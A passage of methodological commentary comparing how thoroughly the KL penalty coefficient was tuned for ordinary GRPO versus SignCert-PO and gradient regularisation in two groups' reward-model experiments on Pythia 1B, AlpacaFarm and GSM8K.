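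For ordinary GRPO with Pythia 1B, they tried KL penalty coefficients (betas) of 0, 0.001, 0.005, 0.01, 0.1 and 0.2, and 0.01 worked best. They tested nothing between 0.01 and 0.1, which is an important gap because every fixed beta that Ackermann and colleagues tried for Pythia 1B on this task falls in that range. In Ackermann and colleagues' experiments, ordinary GRPO with a tuned beta won 62.2% of comparisons under the same gold reward model, slightly more than SignCert-PO's 60.0%.

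The two results aren't directly comparable. Ackermann and colleagues trained their reward model on about 278,000 comparisons, against about 116,000 for Ono and colleagues, and used a learning rate three times as high. The extra data alone might account for the difference. When Ono and colleagues generated five times as many comparisons and retuned beta, ordinary GRPO reached 63.3% and the best SignCert-PO setting reached 68.0%. Retraining the reward model on the policy's own responses during the run also raised ordinary GRPO to 57.6%. Testing betas from 0.03 to 0.08 with the original 116,000 comparisons would show how much of SignCert-PO's advantage a better-tuned penalty could match.

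Ackermann and colleagues' own comparisons vary in the same way. On AlpacaFarm, they tried two betas for the 3-billion-parameter policy and only one value of gamma, so gradient regularisation won there without more tuning. On GSM8K, they tuned neither beta nor gamma, but tried two learning rates for gradient regularisation and for training without regularisation. The 55.5% with a KL penalty is therefore a lower bound on what the penalty can achieve with that judge, and gradient regularisation's 12-point lead might shrink with a better beta.
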